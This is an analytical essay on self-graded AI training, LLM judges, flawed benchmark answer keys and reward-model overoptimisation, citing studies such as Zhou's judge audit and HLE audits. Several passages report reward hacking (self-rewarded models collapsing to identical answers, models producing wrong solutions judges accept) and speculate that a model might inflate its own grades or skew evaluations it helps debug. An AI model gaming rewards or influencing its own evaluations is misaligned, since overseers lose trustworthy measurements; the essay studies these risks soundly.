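Zhou first tried to fix the judge by telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the model's answer if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the model's answer as right only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer throughout.

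A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than the share of those problems it gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of them, so working independently it would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The judge that accepted 71.9% must have based its verdicts partly on the answers it was shown, whatever its instructions were.

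But Zhou changed more than the order of the steps. In the first arrangement, the judge gave its own verdict, while in the second, a fixed rule decided whether two answers matched. Longer reasoning may also have helped. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens (fragments of words), while the model that solved the problems first could reason step by step and use up to 2,048.

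When Zhou used such independent solutions as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy again stayed flat.

Writing a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the judge with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were wrong, and its gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

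The audit's design limits what it can show about stronger systems. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a final answer and a brief explanation. With reasoning on, the same model could solve 93% of the problems, so it could catch nearly all its own mistakes. A frontier model on a problem at the edge of its ability is already reasoning as well as it can, so no stronger version of it is available to grade the answer. The commit-first results also come from only 128 questions.

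### Self-rewarded training that works for a while

Models can nevertheless improve by rewarding themselves. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that matched it.

Training a model on its own most common answer can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. If the model answers 32 times, its most common answer will nearly always be right, and training will make that answer more frequent. But if one wrong answer comes up half the time, training will reinforce that answer instead.

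At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with a real answer key. With the third and hardest set, it did as well at first and reached its best result after 400 to 600 steps, but then the model's accuracy collapsed just as its reward shot up. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's output, they found strings of nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

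That behaviour earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always match the most common one. It is like always writing "1", though the model took longer to find it. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse. Although the training itself needs no answer key, they use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. In their model, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Each round looks for a new model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the old one. If a round works perfectly, the new probability of each response is proportional to

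(old probability)^(1 + β)

where β sets how far the model may move. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and β is 1, so that each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first answer goes to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This happens whether it is right or wrong.

The theorem deals with the less tidy case in which each round learns from n examples. After enough rounds, the share of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

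1 / (γδ√(cn))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any question in any round, and γ measures the narrowest lead of a favourite over the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero throughout, and that the ideal model is among those that training can reach. The effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

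The bound does not refer to the right answer. The theorem shows only that the model becomes more confident in its answer, though Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. A model that initially favours a wrong answer can fully satisfy the bound, much as crystal gazing passes Lewis's test of immodesty.

Becoming more confident can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, but it gives other answers often enough that it is right only half the time. If it learns to always give its most common answer, its accuracy will rise from 50% to 70%, but no higher. This probably explains much of the early gain that Shafayat and colleagues saw, since their reward also reinforces the most common answer. But it can't explain all of the gain, because when they trained the model on the test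 questions themselves, without the answers, its most common answers also became more accurate. Presumably, what it learned on one problem helped with others.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Self-grading is more likely to work when a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can find one. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding 7 × 3 − 2 may take several attempts, but checking it takes a moment.

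In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 on arithmetic puzzles, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution, so the model's commentary couldn't affect the verdict. With the best of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when an ordinary program checked the sums. With the three less explicit prompts, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's rewards became less accurate.

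Simonds and colleagues designed the best prompt to reduce false positives, and they used the checking program to see which prompts failed. They therefore had an answer key when they chose the successful judge, although the judge didn't need one during training.

The method also worked for integrals, which are hard to find but can be checked by differentiating. The model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged its solutions. It reached 43% on questions from the qualifying exam for an integration contest at MIT, an improvement of 8%, and then levelled off. In another experiment, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, judged a model that scored 50%. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised that model's score to 67%. Unlike in Zhou's remedy, the judge didn't have to be the better solver, because it could check a solution without finding one.

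GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the smaller judges and less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. But a more capable model may also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses, and Simonds and colleagues leave open whether this ability grows faster than the ability to resist being fooled. Africa and Ting suggest that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people trust or deploy it. Neither experiment could test this. Simonds and colleagues, Africa and Ting, Shafayat and colleagues, and Zhou all trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

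### Is a judge's approval always circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the problem would remain however low the measured error rate. They describe an AI agent that consults a "risk expert", which is another language model. The expert answers "high risk", and the software stores this guess alongside results from databases and sensors, treating it as an observation because it came through a trusted channel. They say the same happens when one language model judges another's work. Because both models produce the same kind of output, the support from a judge's approval is "circular by construction", and a better judge would not help.

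Romanchuk and Bondar support this with a theorem. It assumes that the system treats what the agent says and what its tools return as interchangeable, accepts every tool's result as an observation, and lets text from language models affect which claims it accepts. In such a system, claims from language models help to certify other claims from language models. They say that the theorem covers only systems built this way. It would not apply to a system that labelled text from language models and never treated it as observation.

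They are right that calling a judge a tool doesn't make its verdicts more reliable. But Zhou's figures contradict their stronger claim that a judge's approval can't support an answer. After training, 20% of the model's answers were right. The ordinary judge accepted about 97% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.07, raising the probability from 20% to 21%. When the same model solved each problem without seeing the answer, it accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. Its approval then multiplied the odds by about 80 or more, raising the probability to at least 95%.

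Both verdicts came from one language model, and neither drew on any new observation. By Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, neither could add support, because a step counts only if it brings in a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference. That definition is too strict. An accountant who adds a column of figures a second time brings in neither, yet people rightly trust the total more when the two results agree. The value of a second attempt depends on whether it could have come out differently if the first was wrong.

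Romanchuk and Bondar could correctly reply that these figures come from Zhou's answer key, and that without it nobody would know which verdicts to trust. It would be circular for a developer to ask the ordinary judge whether its own verdicts were reliable. But someone who has measured a judge's error rates on questions with known answers can apply those rates to similar questions without known answers.

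The measurement can go out of date, though. The ordinary judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after two rounds. Zhou's comparison of judges on the same answers shows the rate rising even for models that took no part in the training, so the increase came from changes in the answers, not in the judge. The judge that solved each problem first accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after it.

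## Benchmarks and reward models that depend on the systems they score

Zhou could measure a judge's error rates because GSM8K came with an answer key. Developers usually get known answers from a benchmark and treat its answer key as a fixed reference. But the key is often not independent of the systems it scores, because of how people build and use benchmarks.

### Questions that models get wrong

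A benchmark doesn't separate models once they all score above 90%, so many benchmark makers look for questions that current models fail. The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, as a response to high scores on older tests. HLE accepted only questions that frontier models failed, and *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) connects this rule to errors in the answer key.

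The rule favours questions with wrong keys because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 5% have wrong keys. A model solves 80% of the questions with correct keys and matches the wrong key on 2% of the others.

| | Submitted | Kept because the model "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 950 | 190 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 49 |

Of the 239 questions kept, 49 (about 20%) have wrong answer keys, so a model that always gave the right answer would score about 80% on this benchmark.

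The model fails 98% of questions with wrong keys and 20% of sound questions, so a failure multiplies the odds that the key is wrong by 4.9. This multiplier grows as models improve. If the model solved 95% of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept would have wrong keys.

Keeping only the questions that several models fail could make this much worse. If four such models made unrelated mistakes, all four would fail only one or two of the 950 sound questions, and 46 of the 48 or so questions kept would have wrong keys. In practice, models tend to fail the same questions, which makes a panel of judges less useful but here keeps more of the sound questions in the benchmark.

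The filter also distorts comparisons between models. The model in the example failed every sound question that was kept, but an equally able model with different weaknesses would get many of them right. Low scores at a benchmark's launch may therefore reflect little besides the filtering.

Google DeepMind used a similar incentive in November 2026, when it launched Humanity's First Exam, a test of simple everyday questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that frontier models still fail. Wrong answers in the key should be easier to catch than in HLE, because checking an everyday answer doesn't take an expert.

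### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in HLE with one of its agents and outside experts. As Ríos reports, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. If 8% of submissions had wrong answer keys, the multiplier of 4.9 from the example would produce an error rate of 30%.

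Other auditors have found different rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles, and the key assumed 10 million, although 1 million is equally standard.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation printed with the answer, and many of the uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked, so these counts don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The table below shows some of the models' scores on the text-only questions before and after revision. Its last two columns cover only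 questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |

Errors in the key had made every model look worse, but the order of the models on the full set stayed the same.

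Part of the improvement comes from how the audit worked. Several frontier models tried each question eight times, and the reviewers treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a warning sign. Models also suggested some of the repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. An audit like this is most likely to change a key when models disagree with it, so it tends to raise their scores.

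One revision concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original key said less than always, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is right in theory, although the original author had been thinking about real machines. (Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those scored, but the Qwen model in their results gained about as much as its rivals.)

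The evaluation company Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE as a legacy benchmark. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes the replacement, HLE-Diamond, as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Because the questions differ, a higher score on HLE-Diamond than on HLE isn't by itself evidence of progress. Whether the smaller set is sounder depends on how its makers chose which questions to remove. Dropping every question where models' answers differ from the answer key would remove questions with wrong keys, but also sound questions that the models get wrong.

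Software benchmarks have the same problem, with tests in place of written answers. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a bug in a real project and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and selected 500 as sound, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 of the 500, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so they rejected correct fixes that used any other name.

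The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Choosing tasks this way raises the share of flawed ones, as it also does when people build a benchmark. About 82 of the 138 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed.

An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files the original programmers changed, so a fix that breaks something elsewhere can pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. At a pass rate of 80%, that would inflate the score by about six percentage points.

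### Training towards the score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. If someone generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, on average half of its lead over a typical answer will come from quality and half from error. Another grader whose errors were unrelated to the first's would therefore find only half the lead on average. Training a model on the score can do more damage than selecting answers by it, because the model can learn to produce whatever causes the error.

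The crudest way to train towards a benchmark score is to train on the answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects, and OpenAI found that each model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software.

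Keeping some answers secret lets researchers look for this effect. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and has access to many of its solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with the rest. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest set, where OpenAI lacked some of the problems as well as their solutions, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. But only 53 problems in the main set had secret solutions, so that comparison has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and can't rule out a moderate advantage from access.

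Reward models face more pressure than benchmarks because developers train systems directly to raise the scores that reward models give. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. In each comparison, a person has chosen the better of two answers, and the test counts how often the reward model scores that answer higher. If the people who chose liked confident answers too much, both the training and the test comparisons contain that bias, and learning it raises the reward model's test score.

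Such a test also covers only ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the top score however bad the answer is. Only about two in 1,000 test comparisons would include the trick, so it could lower the reward model's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who generated 1,000 answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one would pick one with the trick 63% of the time.

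Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a larger one, which they called the gold standard, and then looked for answers that the small models scored highly. As they searched harder, the small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they kept the best of many answers, the gold score followed the formula

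gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

The gold standard was itself a reward model, with 6 billion parameters, because having people score so many answers would have cost too much. The experiment treated this model's scores as correct, even when they were mistaken, so it shows what happens when developers rely on an imitation of a judge but doesn't measure how far the judge departs from what people want.

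Later researchers have asked whether tests of reward models predict the results of training. RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, using new prompts from people. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Its scores predicted well which reward models would be good at choosing the best of several finished answers, but they predicted training results less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could give poor results in training if it had been built from a different base model than the model being trained. RewardBench 2 also depends partly on AI systems for its answer key, since language models judged which answers to its factual questions were correct.

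*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason for the gap. A reward model that gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 ranks all pairs correctly and would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. But the rewards hardly differ, so a model training on them would learn very slowly. A reward model that makes some mistakes but gives most right answers 0.9 and most wrong ones 0.1 could teach faster. The paper proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher for this reason, and that one that works for one language model may fail for another. An accuracy test alone can't detect this, because how well a reward model teaches depends on the answers that the model in training tends to give.

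### When a benchmark redefines the ability

Under Goodhart's law, the target stays the same while the score drifts away from it. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that the target may move too. Every benchmark contains assumptions about what an ability is. When success on a benchmark becomes the main sign of progress, researchers choose designs that do well on it and gradually come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark detects. In the terms used for the metre bar, a standard built to track something ends up defining it. Kalaitzidis calls this the circularity problem and distinguishes it from contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions.

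On this account, researchers inside such a field can't see the limits of their approach. When systems fail in new situations, the researchers add data or training and test them on the same kind of task. Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal for machines that learn on their own, in which Dupoux and colleagues criticise current systems for learning almost nothing after release and draw on theories that treat learning as continual adjustment to an environment. But according to Kalaitzidis, the proposal's evaluation measures outcomes on tasks with fixed solutions, so a system that reached the same outcomes without adjusting to anything would pass.

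Kalaitzidis therefore proposes starting from the claimed ability, working out what mechanism it requires, and checking whether the benchmark can distinguish systems that have the mechanism from systems that don't. This only helps if the theory of the mechanism is right. The mechanism also may not matter for many purposes, since someone who hires a translator wants good translations, however the translator produces them.

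Psychologists have a longer-established account of what justifies interpreting a test's scores in a particular way. Many of the things they measure, such as intelligence or anxiety, are constructs, abstract properties that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Psychologists look for evidence of this by testing the predictions that its scores will agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and differ from measures of things that should be distinct (discriminant validity).

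In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this account to AI. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is fairly good evidence that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, because the problems require similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They conclude that validity is a property of a claim and its evidence, so a benchmark can support a modest claim without supporting an ambitious one. This also matters outside research, because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

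Kalaitzidis's worry fits into their framework under consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. One question under that heading is whether an emphasis on Olympiad problems narrows research. But a benchmark maker can meet the other requirements in a circular way. If convergent validity is just agreement with other benchmarks, and the makers all share assumptions about the ability being tested, the agreement may come from those assumptions, as it did for the four judges with one encyclopedia.

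The history of SWE-bench partly supports each side. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because higher scores no longer meant better software development, a judgment it could make only by distinguishing the ability from the score. But for the time being it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of the same type, which also gives models tasks from existing projects and grades them with hidden tests. A later audit found that many of those tests were broken as well.

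Kalaitzidis accepts that the proposed method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions as well as benchmarks built by the method do. This test could settle the larger dispute. The existing evidence is mixed. Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods which improve results on several benchmarks tend to improve them on new tasks too, but that benchmark results don't always carry over to real use. Kalaitzidis analyzes one proposal and reports no experiment, so the circularity thesis identifies a real risk but doesn't establish how common it is.

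### Models that help with their own evaluations

Developers now use language models to build tests, run them and interpret the results. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Scale AI used models with web search to flag questions whose answers were easy to look up, and people then checked each flagged question. Any such question that the models missed could stay in the benchmark.

Epoch AI used AI for a more sensitive task, writing 18 of the 68 formal problem statements in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. It took the other 50 from an existing project. A program called Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust a model's claim that its proof is correct. But the problems must be written in Lean's formal language, and Lean can't check whether that version matches what mathematicians meant. Epoch AI reviewed the statements but warned that errors might remain. If a model accidentally wrote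 an easier statement, another could prove it and receive credit for solving an open problem.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models, including the related GPT-5.2-Chat, over up to 15 turns. A judge model then rated how much each one remembered. When a model reproduced the original fix word for word, a person could confirm it by comparing the two texts. A finding that a model remembered nothing would be harder to confirm, because GPT-5 might have asked the wrong questions.

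Anthropic disclosed a more direct dependence in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. Staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic recognised that a model with bad aims could use such a role to influence the measurements, but didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Even a model with no aims of its own could affect the results. If it noticed bugs that lowered its score more readily than bugs that raised it, fixing the ones it found would push the score up.

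In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, based on ratings by its own models. How much to trust such a figure depends on the raters' mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rater decides for each piece of work whether Claude or a person led it. If it recognises 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the rest, then

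true share = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%

If the judge wrongly credits Claude with 20% of the work it didn't lead, Claude's true share is only about 9%. If the judge makes no such mistakes but overlooks a third of Claude's work, the true share is 39%. Chae and colleagues found that a label naming the judge as the author raised scores, which suggests that errors in Claude's favour are possible. But their experiment rated story ideas, so it can't show how often either error occurs here. Measuring that would require a set of work for which people had separately established who led it.

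### Errors that models find

Models that disagree with an answer key are sometimes right, and people can often check. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review of the benchmark flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems, so a key can be badly wrong even when no model helped write it.

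OpenAI used a similar process on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated system examined the models' attempts and failures and flagged 200 tasks as broken, while OpenAI reports that human reviewers identified 249. The Decoder describes one task where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

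These cases suggest that a model can sometimes provide evidence about a standard that judges it. When a model flags a question, people can check the flag by working through the mathematics or reading the test themselves. The model's motives and biases then matter little for the errors it finds, but they still affect which errors it misses. Even if all 200 flags had been correct, the automated system would have missed at least 49 of the 249 tasks that people identified, or about a fifth.

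Reviewing only the questions where models disagree with the answer key misses errors that the models share with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and sent a multiple-choice question for human review only if no more than one model matched the key. The review found that the key was wrong on two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. If two or more models had given the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because they had learned the same mistake from textbooks, the question would not have been reviewed.

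If reviewers correct only the answer keys that models contradict, the remaining errors all favour the models. Suppose a benchmark has 50 wrong keys, of which models contradict 30 and match 20. The 30 lower the models' scores and the 20 raise them. The review corrects the 30 but leaves the 20. To find such errors, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the questions that the models appeared to get right.

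## What makes an outside anchor, and what it costs

People who check a sample of answers also make mistakes, and if their mistakes resemble the model's, the check is less reliable than it appears. How well a person, a program or a record of events can serve as an anchor depends on four conditions.

1. Independence: when the system gets something wrong, the anchor is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too.
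2. Distance from training: nobody has trained the system to satisfy the anchor or a copy of it.
3. Power to fail: the anchor would reject the system's work if the work were bad.
4. Relevance: the anchor's verdicts are about the property that people want to measure.

The hidden answer key in Zhou's audit met all four conditions, which is how it exposed a judge that accepted nearly everything. Many sources meet only some of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests coding judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Those 39 labels may not be independent, because a judge could agree with them by making the same mistakes as the labelling model.

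Human raters are no longer independent of training once developers use their ratings as rewards. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training a model on human feedback can make people accept more of its wrong outputs. The raters haven't changed, but the model has learned what convinces them.

A judge's consistency is easy to mistake for an ability to reject bad claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gave seven language-model judges pairs of scientific claims that differed by one small edit. When the edit changed only the format or wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time, so a test of consistency would have rated them highly. When the edit made the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by removing "may", they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

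An anchor can meet the other three conditions without being relevant. A spelling test, for example, is independent of a novelist, played no part in the novelist's training and can return a fail, but it doesn't measure how good the novels are.

### Proof checkers and hidden tests

A proof checker such as Lean does very well on every condition except relevance, since the formal statement it checks may not be the one people meant. Because the checker applies fixed rules, neither a persuasive style nor months of training a model against it changes which proofs it accepts.

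Hidden program tests are a weaker outside anchor than proofs. A proof holds for every case its statement covers, while tests try a program on only a few inputs. As SWE-bench showed, tests can also be too strict or too lenient, and models may have seen the solutions in training.

Li found a case where it isn't obvious whether the program or the judge was right. τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents that gives a reward if the company's database ends up in the correct state. One of two agents scored nine percentage points higher than the other on this measure, but a language-model judge ranked them the other way round, because it penalised a procedural habit that the reward ignores. If the habit annoys customers, a manager might side with the judge. Li treats database states and test results as reference standards and avoids calling them the truth. (An agent that did nothing at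 all would also pass any task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database.)

### People as the standard

No program can check an essay or a piece of business advice, so the anchor is usually human judgment, sometimes from only one person. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 language models as judges on items covering topics such as harmful behaviour and factual accuracy. They report that the better judges' assessments correlate highly with human assessments. But a single annotator labelled all 534 items, so a judge that shared that annotator's blind spots would have scored better than one without them.

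Adding annotators helps only if they all answer the same question. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a popular set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies used these ratings to validate language-model judges, but asked the judges to score from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries. One study told the judge that the lowest score meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A judge's scores may correlate well with the human ratings under any of these instructions, but it is unclear what quality they both measure.

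People also respond to style. Chen and colleagues tested how well simple predictors could reproduce the labels in five public sets that researchers use to validate judges. The predictors used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, which don't show whether an answer is right. Four of the sets can be treated as pairs of answers with one marked as better, so random guessing would match half the labels. The predictors matched between 55% and 67% on those four. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, the only one of the four whose labels are human votes.

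The voters may have been swayed by length, or fuller answers may be both longer and better. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. The result still weakens any argument that a judge must be good because it agrees with people, since a judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes would do only slightly better than a program that just picks the longer answer.

For their own experiment, Chen and colleagues had people rather than models decide whether each edit really overstated a claim. One family of models wrote the edits, a second screened them and a third supplied the judges. Three people then compared each pair of sentences without knowing which one was the edit, and agreement between any two of them averaged 85%. The researchers had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit with agreement below 75%, and they dropped two.

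One of the two edits added a descriptive phrase to the sentence, and agreement on it was 40%. In a later batch of 46 padded sentences, one annotator thought the addition changed the claim in 32, while the other two saw a change in almost none. That annotator agreed with the others on most other items. The instructions did not settle whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims, so there was no agreed standard for judging these edits.

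Experts are also hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on executive decisions, acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also becomes harder as the original experts move on, and eventually somebody has to repeat the whole study.

### What happens after release

Bug reports, refunds and accident records don't seem to have these problems, since they concern what people ultimately care about. For example, a customer who cancels an order isn't repeating a language model's mistake.

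But such records arrive late, often after a newer model has replaced the one they describe, and other things will have changed in the meantime. Suppose an old coding assistant succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 90% of the tasks its users give it are routine. Its overall success rate is 90.5%. A new assistant succeeds on 97% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones. Its users trust it more, so they give it as many hard tasks as routine ones, and its overall rate is 78.5%. The recorded success rate falls by 12 points, although the new assistant is better at both kinds of task.

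Comparing tasks of similar difficulty would solve this, if somebody had recorded which tasks were hard. A harder problem to fix is that the records contain only the failures people noticed. Readers don't complain about a wrong answer that convinces them, so this anchor is least able to catch the convincing errors that self-graded training tends to produce.

### Tasks measured in human hours

Benchmark percentages have no unit, so a rise from 80% to 90% may be a small or large gain in ability, depending on the questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, called the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons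 are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The human timings are independent of the models, since training a model can't change how long people took, but they can still be wrong. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23 hours.

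The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

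As with mercury thermometers, equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in the thing measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

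Kinniment and colleagues also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because models are moving beyond the range that human timings cover. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, so it has to keep building longer ones. Timing three people on a week-long work task takes 120 hours of skilled labour and yields one point on the scale. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so those people can no longer set the top of the scale.

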